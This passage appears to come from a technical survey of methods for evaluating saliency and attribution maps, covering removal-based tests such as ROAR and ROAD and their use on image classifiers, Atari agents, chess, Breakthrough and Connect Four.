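The choice of substitute can also reward an attribution for evidence that isn't in the image. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, searched directly for the pixels that best preserve a classifier's output when noise replaces all the others. For a mask $s$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and random noise $n$, they solved

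$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_n\left[\left(f(x) - f(s \odot x + (1-s) \odot n)\right)^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i \le k.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $k$ limits how much of the image the mask can keep. This is very close to what a deletion or insertion test measures. Variants that covered many values of $k$ beat other attribution methods on such a test.

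*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) reports that all four versions of the optimiser produced masks for a photograph of a bird that showed a bird's head not present in the photograph. The noise that replaced the removed pixels did not depend on the pixels around it, so the outline of the kept pixels stood out. The optimiser could therefore select dark pixels that formed a shape the classifier recognised as a bird. A plain gradient map of the same photograph did not show this head.

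The mask preserved the output "bird", so it was excellent by the metric's standard, but it was a false explanation of the original photograph. The failure began with the metric, and the method reproduced it because it was built to optimise that metric.

Wäldchen and colleagues note that conditional substitution would have prevented this, because it would probably have filled the area around dark pixels with more dark pixels. Macdonald and colleagues, citing Janzing and colleagues, had deliberately avoided it because a fill that adapts to the data can hide what a classifier relies on. Both concerns are justified, since independent noise lets the mask create features that weren't in the image, and a realistic fill can restore the snow that was removed.

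Off-manifold inputs also make deception possible. Someone can replace a biased model with another that behaves identically on real data but differently on the artificial inputs that explanation methods use. Wäldchen and colleagues list such attacks on LIME, Grad-CAM and several other methods.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. The new networks have learned to ignore the filler colour, so a drop in accuracy should come from lost information.

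"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested ROAR (remove and retrain) on data with 16 features, of which only 4 were known to be informative. The test used a ranking in exactly the wrong order, so the uninformative features were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. On photographs, three gradient methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking.

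The main drawback of retraining is that it tests new networks instead of the one that produced the attributions, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the credit example, a model retrained without the home column would learn to use the tax column and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then score the home column as unimportant, although it was the only one the original model used. Hooker and colleagues remove different fractions of the features so that accuracy drops once every copy of the information is gone, but this doesn't reveal which copy the original model relied on. Retraining also takes a lot of computation (their experiments needed 540 altered datasets) and is impossible for anyone who can only query a model.

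*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised version presented at a 2026 workshop) shows another weakness. Blurring an attribution map can improve its ROAR score without adding information, as it did for the localisation scores earlier. Blurring the maps before running ROAR improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the maximum over small neighbourhoods improved it in 74.

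The cause seems to be the shape of the removed region. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed half of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with the scattered pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle removed, so the rectangle looked like a much better explanation, even though neither choice used any information about the network. A network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but a large hole may cover most of the bird.

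### Filling pixels from their neighbours

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues had already found a different problem with shape. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good attribution causes the object to be removed. A retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the attribution looks bad. They trained a network on only the removal masks for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that had the full pictures.

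ROAD ("remove and debias") makes missing pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have brightness values of 100, 100, 110 and 110 and the diagonal ones 90, 100, 110 and 120, the new pixel's value before noise is 420/6 + 420/12 = 105. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together.

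Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours made the results much more consistent. After retraining, the rankings from removing the most relevant pixels first and the least relevant first had a correlation of 0.61, compared with −0.01 for a constant fill. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 for most relevant first and 0.94 for least relevant first), so ROAD skips the retraining and takes about 1% of ROAR's computing time.

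But consistent rankings can still share a bias. Song and colleagues repeated their blurring test on ROAD and improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. They tested only images, so the size of this bias on other kinds of data is unknown.

ROAD also depends on neighbours being similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89. Neighbouring table columns or chess squares may not be similar, so an average of age and postcode would not be a plausible guess at an applicant's income.

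*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) also avoids retraining. It regenerates the input video after removing content and compares the result with a random deletion of the same amount. This comparison is a useful control in any domain. Regeneration still needs a good generator and, like any realistic fill, might restore the evidence that was removed.

### Training with features missing

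A third repair is to hide features often during ordinary training, so that inputs with hidden features are no longer off-manifold. Wäldchen and colleagues did this with Connect Four agents by hiding the colours of random pieces.

Such training also changes what the model learns. The credit model, which would otherwise ignore the tax column, would learn to use it whenever the home column was blank. An accurate explanation of this model might therefore be wrong about a model trained on complete applications.

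Sridhar and colleagues compared this repair with cheaper ones on medical images, text and tables. They fine-tuned models on inputs with about half the features missing, and also tried a simple correction called MCal, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its outputs:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

Here $z$ holds the model's raw scores for each class on a damaged input. MCal fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected scores favour the class the model predicted for the undamaged input. MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as fine-tuning did. On two of the three tabular datasets, XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse.

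These results are encouraging, but the bias measure compares how often the model predicts each class on damaged and undamaged inputs. A model could get those frequencies right and still misjudge individual cases. The correction also uses the original answer as its target even when the decisive evidence is gone, such as when a black patch covers the whole tumour. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP did find features that better preserved the corrected model's predictions, but these explanations may not apply to the original model.

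### Why photographs hide the problem

In a photograph, a poor substitute for the removed pixels is easy to overlook. People see a grey square as something covering part of the scene, and they can still recognise the rest. Each step of a deletion test usually changes only a small part of the image, so the model's output tends to follow a smooth curve, with no visible break where the input stops resembling a photograph.

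Other inputs have fewer features, and each often carries more of the meaning. Removing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and replacing it with a text model's special mask token doesn't necessarily solve this. Removing a king from a chess position makes the position illegal.

Removing features from a photograph is no safer than removing them from a board game position. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a random arrangement of Connect Four pieces can still be a valid position if each player has the right number, whereas random pixels almost never form a valid image. A substitute board position can also be checked against the rules of the game, but photographs have no such rules, and a damaged image that looks fine to a person may be far from anything the network was trained on.

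## What goes wrong in chess, Go and Atari?

Atari 2600 games are a standard test for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The agent receives the screen as pixels, so methods built for images run on it unchanged. But the game is about objects, such as a ball, a paddle or a wall of bricks. The agent also has more than one output to explain, because it rates every possible action and often estimates how well the game is going.

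### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted occlusion to such agents. They blurred a small area instead of covering it, because a grey square adds a colour and edges of its own. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades with distance. The altered frame is

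$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M.$$

Write $\pi_u$ for the network's raw scores for all actions and $V$ for its estimate of future reward. Each pixel then gets two importance scores, one for the choice of action and one for the estimate:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2 \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(I')\right)^2$$

In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, blurring the ball smears its few bright pixels into the dark background, so the agent has less information about where the ball is. Blurring empty space far from any object leaves the image unchanged, so that space scores zero even if the agent depends on it being empty.

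The method passed a test in which the right answer was known. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's next move, then trained some agents with these hints and others with random values in their place. Both groups played at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed the difference. Of 31 students asked which of two agents had the more robust strategy, 35.5% chose the one without real hints after watching plain video, and 58.1% did after seeing the maps.

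Their interpretation of a Pong agent is less secure. The agent won over 95% of the time, often with the same shot. Before that shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of movements that exploited a predictable opponent. They may be right, but the network also has a memory of earlier frames, which the blur doesn't change, so the agent could have used the ball's earlier positions without needing the current one.

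### Moving the bricks

Researchers rarely test their interpretations of saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three hypotheses they had formed by watching saliency maps. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters change the game's state directly. The game then draws the new screen itself, so it contains no blurs or grey squares. They repeated the tests with gradient maps, blur-based maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

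The first hypothesis was that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall, and saliency maps mark it brightly, which suggests that the hypothesis is right. If it is, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The tunnel became dimmer when they shifted the bricks in one direction and brighter when they shifted them in the other. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

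In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps marked the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure. The second hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. The agents earned less reward, to varying degrees, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 across the four interventions.

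The third hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically clear correlation between distance and saliency (−0.28). When the researchers moved the enemies directly, the correlations were only between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but not for confirming them. That is sound, but it doesn't imply that the maps were unfaithful. The Breakout network may respond to a tunnel only in certain places, in which case a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. In Amidar, changing the score did change how the agent played, so the map correctly marked the score, but it couldn't show what the agent used it for. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) likewise note in *Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps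 for explaining Atari agents* that when a hypothesis fails, either the map was wrong or the observer misread it.

### Which output and which colour?

Huber and colleagues compared five methods without relying on an observer, using agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite. Three of the methods came from image classification: occlusion, LIME and RISE, which covers the picture with random masks. The other two were Greydanus and colleagues' blur method and SARFA, which explains a single move. Puri, Verma and colleagues developed SARFA mainly for chess in *Explain Your Move* (2019).

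They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A faithful map should change at the first step, because the output layer directly determines the action, but the blur method's maps changed little. The problem came from the choice of output to score. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, largely fixed it, while using black instead of blur made hardly any difference.

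Next they ran an insertion test on 1,000 screens from each game, starting from either a black screen or random noise. They recorded two outputs. One was the network's value for the chosen action, $q(I,a)$, which mostly reflects how good the whole situation is. The other was the action's advantage over the average action:

$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} q(I,a')$$

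Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible actions. The results for Pac-Man (higher is better) show how much depends on these choices:

| Method, and what it puts over removed pixels | Value, black start | Value, noise start | Advantage, black start | Advantage, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
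| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black squares is the best method in the first column and worse than a random map in the second. Changing the squares to grey reverses this, probably because random noise is grey on average. Occlusion does better on value, while SARFA does better on advantage. Huber and colleagues had tuned all the methods on this same metric, trying 4,918 settings, and still found none that did well on all four versions.

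The value scores are also hard to interpret. They are multiples of the network's output for the complete screen, so a score of 3.08 means some half-restored screens got much higher values than the real one. These screens are off-manifold inputs, so a high value for one of them is weak evidence of a good explanation.

None of the Pac-Man SARFA maps the researchers looked at marked the displayed score, although maps from the other methods often did. The researchers find this reasonable because a player doesn't need the score to choose a move. But Amidar players don't need it either, and changing it still affected the agents' play, so a game's rules are an unreliable guide to what an agent has learned to use.

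### Taking a piece off the board

Chess seems better suited to removal, because taking a knight off the board usually leaves another position that a chess program can evaluate. In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) points out that chess teachers have long told students to imagine removing pieces to see what matters. He computed Shapley values for the pieces, using evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess program. Chess also has a natural baseline, because a board with only the two kings is always a draw.

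Stockfish reports its evaluation $s$ in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Spinnato converted this to a winning probability for White:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

The conversion affects how much a piece appears to matter. An extra pawn in an equal position raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.59. If White is already eight pawns ahead, the same pawn raises it only from 0.95 to 0.96. Explaining the centipawn score instead would give the pawn 100 points in both cases.

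Removing a piece sometimes produces an illegal position. In the earlier checkmate example, White has a rook on a8 and Black's king is on g8, behind its own pawns on f7, g7 and h7. If a white bishop is added on d8, between the rook and the king, and it is White's turn, removing the bishop leaves Black in check on White's turn, which cannot happen in chess. Spinnato's method then gives the turn to Black, and if a position is still illegal after the turn changes, the method counts it as a draw. Changing the turn means that the comparison measures the loss of the bishop and the loss of a turn together. Counting a position as a draw gives it the same result regardless of which pieces are on the board.

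Kings can't be removed from the board, so Spinnato leaves them out, as do Puri and colleagues. In a 2015 game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move was a quiet king move to g1, and Spinnato's method could not give the king any credit for it. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, a thesis, moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them, so the king can receive a score. Unlike a score from removing a piece, this score measures how much it matters that the king is on its current square rather than another, and it depends on which other squares the test tries.

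Empty squares cause the opposite problem, because they hold nothing to remove. In the checkmate without the bishop, the rook attacks the king only because b8, c8, d8, e8 and f8 are all empty. A removal test can correctly mark the rook and the three pawns, but it must score all five empty squares zero. Empty points matter even more in Go. Players capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and a group that surrounds two separate empty points normally cannot be captured.

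Puri and colleagues suggest measuring the importance of empty squares by adding pieces to them. The evaluator would then have to choose which piece to add. A black knight or a white knight on f8 would block the rook, but each would change the rest of the position differently. Choosing a piece is the same problem as choosing a baseline value for an image, except that the options are up to ten kinds of piece instead of black, grey or blur.

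A method can also remove pieces one at a time or in combination. If two knights guard the same escape square, removing either one may change nothing, so both would score zero. Shapley values avoid this by also considering positions where one knight is already gone. But they average over every combination of pieces, including nearly empty boards that have little to do with the game. Spinnato warns that a piece's score is therefore not the change you would see if you removed it from the actual position. The number of combinations also doubles with each added piece, and he puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, compared with 30 on a full board.

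### Explaining one move

Shapley values of this kind explain why a program rates a position highly, whereas Puri and colleagues wanted to explain why it plays a particular move. In their main example, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping a black rook and queen. The white knight on a4 is essential because it protects the bishop. The white queen plays no part, but earlier methods marked it as important because removing it makes White's position much worse. They also marked a black pawn on c6, whose removal improves a different bishop move without affecting the one Stockfish played.

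SARFA stands for "specific and relevant feature attribution", and it has one term for each of these problems. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the program's value for action $a$ in state $s$, $\hat{a}$ the chosen action and $s'$ the state after removing feature $f$. The first term, specificity, turns the values into shares that add up to one and measures how much the chosen action's share falls:

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

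The second term, relevance, does the same for the remaining actions and measures how much their shares change relative to one another:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq \hat{a}} e^{Q(s,a')}} \quad \text{for } a \neq \hat{a}$$

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a) \ln \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. $K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares and approaches 0 as they change. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either of them is low:

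$$S[f] = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose there are three moves with values 2, 1 and 0, and the program plays the first. Its share is 0.67. Removing a piece could change the values in several ways:

| Values after removal | Fall in the chosen move's own value | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2, 3, 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

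The first row resembles the white queen example: every move's value drops by 1.5, so SARFA gives the piece a score of zero, while a method that uses the raw difference gives it 1.5. In the second row, only the chosen move gets worse, as in the example of the knight that protects the bishop. Here SARFA works as Puri and colleagues intended.

The third row resembles the black pawn. The chosen move keeps its value and another move improves, so by their account the piece should not be salient. But it scores 0.55, nearly as much as the piece in the second row. The relevance term lowers the score only slightly, from 0.58. If both alternatives had risen by 2, to give values of 2, 3 and 2, the term would not lower the score at all, and the piece would score 0.62, exactly as in the second row. The formula uses only differences between values, so it cannot distinguish a chosen move that gets worse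 from alternatives that all get better.

The high score would make sense if the question were "why this move and not that one?", because the pawn spoils the best alternative, but Puri and colleagues set out to answer a different question. The scores also depend on the units. If the same values were in centipawns (200, 100 and 0), the scores in the second and third rows would both be almost exactly 1.

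Removing a piece also changes which moves are legal. SARFA compares only moves that are legal both before and after the removal, so it ignores any move that the removal makes possible. If the removed piece is the one that makes the chosen move, that move no longer exists, so the formulas give no score for the most obviously relevant piece.

### Do the maps help players?

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong club players (rated 1600–2000). Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods: SARFA, Greydanus and colleagues' method, or an earlier method by Rahul Iyer and others that uses the raw fall in the chosen move's value.

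| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues' method | Iyer's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

Players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, and worse with the other two. However, the paper's text describes Iyer's method as marginally better than no map, while its table shows that players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with it and took longer. The introduction reports that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but no comparison in the table gives either figure. At least some of these numbers must be wrong, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

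Even if its numbers were reliable, the study would measure how useful the maps are as hints, not how well they explain Stockfish's moves. A chess coach who marked the key pieces by hand would probably help players at least as much, without knowing how Stockfish chose its move.

### Who decides which pieces matter?

To compare the methods automatically, Puri and colleagues collected 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces important to each move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA scored 0.92 for separating marked from unmarked pieces, meaning that a randomly chosen marked piece had a 92% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen unmarked one. Both earlier methods scored lower. SARFA's score stayed the same when the researchers removed a random unmarked piece from each position.

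This is a test of plausibility, because people decided which pieces count as evidence. DFKI, a German AI research centre, uses the same criterion in its online catalogue of metrics, and Huber and colleagues also classify the chess dataset this way. Plausibility and faithfulness probably differ less here than with photographs, since a chess tactic works for reasons that anyone can check, and a program that finds it by searching ahead must take account of the pieces involved. But the experts chose the important pieces by looking only at the position, so their list is the same for every program. When Spinnato compared Stockfish with Leela, which evaluates positions with a neural network, Stockfish valued a white rook far more than the black queen while Leela rated them about equally, so no single list of important pieces could be faithful to both.

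The rules of chess can replace the experts. Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, published 30 million positions from real games, sorted into no check, check and checkmate, and derived the evidence for each class by rule. For checkmate, it is every piece whose removal would end the mate. For check, it is the start and end squares of all legal moves, which prove that the player can still escape. For no check, it is every square the opponent controls, since the king is on none of them. They trained a network that classified 99% of new positions correctly and compared attributions with these squares. The table gives correlation distances, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no correlation:

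| Method | No check | Check | Checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Plain gradients | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Occlusion is almost perfect for checkmate but the worst of the four methods for check. Plain gradients are the best for no check and the worst for checkmate. The network is the same in each case, and only the definition of the evidence changes. Occlusion does well on checkmate because the rule defines evidence by removal, which is also how occlusion works. For no check, many of the squares that count as evidence are empty. The network's input already represents an empty square with zeros, so blanking one presumably changed nothing.

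Mücke and Pfahler call their squares "near ground-truth" because other explanations would be equally valid. They suspect that the network recognises the absence of check in some other way, in which case a faithful attribution would also score badly in the first column.

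## Can playing a game test an explanation?

Experts and the rules of chess can both supply a list of important pieces, but that list is the same for every program, while the result of a game depends on which program plays. If an attribution names the pieces that matter to a program, the program should lose more games when those pieces are removed or hidden, but not when other pieces are. This is still a deletion test, but it records the winner of a game instead of a network's score for one input.

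### Taking pieces away in Breakthrough

Pálsson and Björnsson (2021), in *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents*, tried this with Breakthrough, a game in which each player tries to get one piece to the far side of the board. All pieces move one square forward, straight or diagonally, and capture only diagonally. There are no draws. They used a board of five columns and six rows, and trained a network in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero on 630,000 games against itself. The network rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the attributions explain this rating.

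The removal test used 10,000 positions, collected by stopping games at random after 10 to 30 moves. For each attribution method, the agent played two games from each position, one with the position unchanged and one without the piece that the method ranked highest for the player to move. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, also reports results for removing the lowest-ranked piece.

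The researchers sorted the positions into nine bins by the network's rating. The table shows how often the player to move won in the middle bin, where the average rating was 0, and in the most favourable bin, where it was 0.90. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding pieces in random orders. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline input back through the network, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients over several baselines.

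| Method | Top piece removed, even positions | Top piece removed, favourable positions | Bottom piece removed, even positions | Bottom piece removed, favourable positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
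| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

In favourable positions, losing the piece that occlusion ranks highest cuts the win rate from 0.90 to 0.50, while losing the gradient method's top-ranked piece cuts it only to 0.66. In the last column, which serves as a control, losing the bottom-ranked piece does not lower the win rate, so these drops do not come simply from being one piece short.

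Occlusion has a built-in advantage in the removal test, as it does in the checkmate test, because the removal test nearly repeats occlusion's calculation. The test uses the results of real games instead of the network's predicted results.

### When losing a piece helps

In even positions, removing the piece that Shapley sampling ranked lowest raised the win rate from 0.51 to 0.58. The rate rose in seven of the nine bins, by 3 to 8 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

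Pálsson suggests that the cause may be zugzwang, where a player would be fine if they could pass but must make a damaging move. Breakthrough pieces never move backwards, so players can run out of safe moves, and experts try to force this on their opponents. Removing a piece could help its owner avoid zugzwang, such as by clearing a square for another piece. But it also takes away that piece's moves, so the effect could go either way. The experiment did not measure how often zugzwang occurred.

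Whatever the cause, the result shows that the evaluator must decide in advance what a low rank means. If scores have a sign, the lowest-ranked piece is the one scored as most harmful to its owner, so a higher win rate without it is a success for the method. If the method ranks pieces only by the size of their scores, removing the lowest-ranked piece should make no difference, so the same rise is an error.

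The choice matters less for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion. Removing the piece each method ranked last lowered the win rate in even positions to between 0.43 and 0.46. These methods had ranked useful pieces last, which is wrong under either interpretation.

### The piece that goes on to win

Pálsson and Björnsson also looked for the smallest set of pieces sufficient to keep an advantage. They began with positions in which the player to move was a slight favourite and removed that player's pieces one at a time, starting with those the explanation method ranked lowest. This is the "least relevant first" deletion curve with win rate as the output. LIME and Shapley sampling did best, while occlusion and gradient times input did clearly worse than the rest.

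In another test, the researchers let the agent finish its games without removing any pieces, noted which piece reached the far side, and checked how highly each method had scored that piece four moves before the end (two by each player). LIME and Shapley sampling scored it highly. Occlusion, which had found the pieces whose loss most hurt the agent's play, did worst of the seven methods.

Backup pieces could explain the reversal. Suppose White is certain to win if it has either of two advanced pieces and certain to lose if it has neither. As with the two knights guarding the same square, occlusion gives each piece a score of 0, while each has a Shapley value of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. One of the two pieces then wins the game, so Shapley sampling does well when the evaluator looks up the winning piece's score. But a method that ranks either piece first does badly in the removal test, because White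 still wins with the other.

Neither method is wrong here. Even on one small board with one agent, the same method can rank first or last depending on the metric.

The winning-piece test is also only loosely related to what the network does, because the network could rate a position correctly without relying on the piece that eventually wins, for instance by counting each side's pieces. Pálsson chose the winning piece because people reading the map would expect it to be important, so the test partly measures plausibility.

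A simple rule might pass this test without using the network. Pálsson trained a second model to predict the attribution scores from basic facts about each piece, such as its row and whether another piece supported it. The row was the strongest predictor for occlusion, Shapley sampling and Integrated Gradients, so a rule that always marks the most advanced piece would probably do well, just as pointing at the centre of a photograph does well in the pointing game. The comparison did not include such a rule.

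### Losing a piece or losing information

Removing a Breakthrough piece changes the game as well as the network's input. Suppose a certain piece has no effect on the network's rating of a position. A faithful attribution gives that piece a score of zero. But the piece can still block and capture in later moves, so removing it makes the network lose more games. The attribution then looks wrong, although the error is in the network's rating.

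Pálsson considers games well suited to removal because the altered board is usually still a valid position. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) argues that adding or removing one chess piece is likely to change the position so drastically that that piece's contribution is hard to isolate. Both views can be right, because the new position may be valid and still pose a different problem from the one the network was rating.

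Connect Four can be used to separate the two effects. Players drop coloured pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. Wäldchen and colleagues left every piece on the board and hid only its colour. Their network received three grids, marking the red pieces, the blue pieces and the empty squares. To hide a colour, they erased the piece from the red or blue grid but did not mark its square as empty, so the input still showed which moves were legal.

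The researchers trained three agents by having them play against themselves, one with all colours visible, one with up to half hidden, and one with up to all hidden. Hiding colours made the agents weaker. Against an opponent that simulated 2,000 games before each move, the first agent had a win rate of 0.91, compared with 0.50 for the second and 0.33 for the third. The researchers chose the second agent for the tournament and could not beat it themselves.

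### A tournament of explanations

Each side in the tournament consisted of an attribution method and a copy of this agent. On every turn, the method received the full board and scored the pieces to explain the move the agent rated best. The agent then received only the colours of the highest-scoring half of the pieces and used them to choose its actual move. One control showed the agent a random half of the colours, and another showed it all of them. Every pair of sides played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

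The methods included DeepShap, which approximates Shapley values by passing contributions back through the network, and Deep Taylor, a relative of LRP. Another was the optimiser that had produced the false bird's head, now set to find the colours that best preserved the probability of the chosen move. The conference slides by Wäldchen and colleagues give the win rates:

| Colours shown | Against the full board | Against DeepShap | Against a random half |
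|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShap's half | 0.263 | – | 0.871 |
| Guided backpropagation's half | 0.254 | 0.502 | 0.861 |
| The optimiser's half | 0.294 | 0.501 | 0.848 |
| Plain gradients' half | 0.217 | 0.427 | 0.819 |
| Deep Taylor's half | 0.226 | 0.433 | 0.805 |
| LRP's half | 0.167 | 0.392 | 0.810 |
| SmoothGrad's half | 0.113 | 0.259 | 0.676 |
| Random half | 0.065 | 0.130 | – |

The top group was DeepShap, guided backpropagation and the optimiser, which were almost exactly even when they played one another. Plain gradients, Deep Taylor and LRP came next. SmoothGrad came last, possibly because it averages over noisy boards that are not valid positions. The standard deviations were between about 0.01 and 0.03, so small differences within a group mean little.

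The controls make these numbers easier to interpret than most deletion scores. Every method beat random selection, and a player shown even the best half of the colours lost about 70% of games to one shown the full board. Guided backpropagation succeeded here, although Hooker and colleagues had found it no better than a random ranking on photographs.

### Three decisive pieces

The tournament has no known correct answer, so Wäldchen and colleagues added a test that has one. They collected 500 boards on which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. They treated the three pieces that this move joined into a line of four as decisive, and checked how many of them each method ranked in its top three.

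This test favoured different methods from the tournament. Plain gradients and LRP, which had ranked in the middle of the tournament, found the decisive pieces far more often than sampled Shapley values did. The optimiser, which had been in the leading group, generally did worse than sampled Shapley values. It often chose pieces that suggested the right move for some reason other than the line of four. Such a choice can win the game without identifying the line that made the move a winning one.

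The weak result for sampled Shapley values was a surprise, because this agent seemed ideal for them. It could handle hidden colours, so nobody had to invent baseline values. Let $t$ be the number of pieces on the board and $\nu(S)$ the probability that the agent gives its chosen move when it sees only the colours of the pieces in $S$. The Shapley value of piece $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{t!}\sum_{\pi}\left(\nu(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - \nu(P_i^{\pi})\right),$$

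where $\pi$ runs over every order of revealing the colours and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of pieces that come before $i$ in that order. Piece $i$ is equally likely to come anywhere in the order. With 20 pieces, it has fewer than ten others before it in half of all orders, so half of the average comes from boards with fewer than half the colours visible.

Even the agent trained with any number of colours hidden chose essentially at random on many such boards. When most colours are missing, there may be no identifiable best move to learn. Training included a small reward for spreading probability over several moves when the agent was unsure, but it was too weak. The Shapley formula then averages the noise from these random choices into every score.

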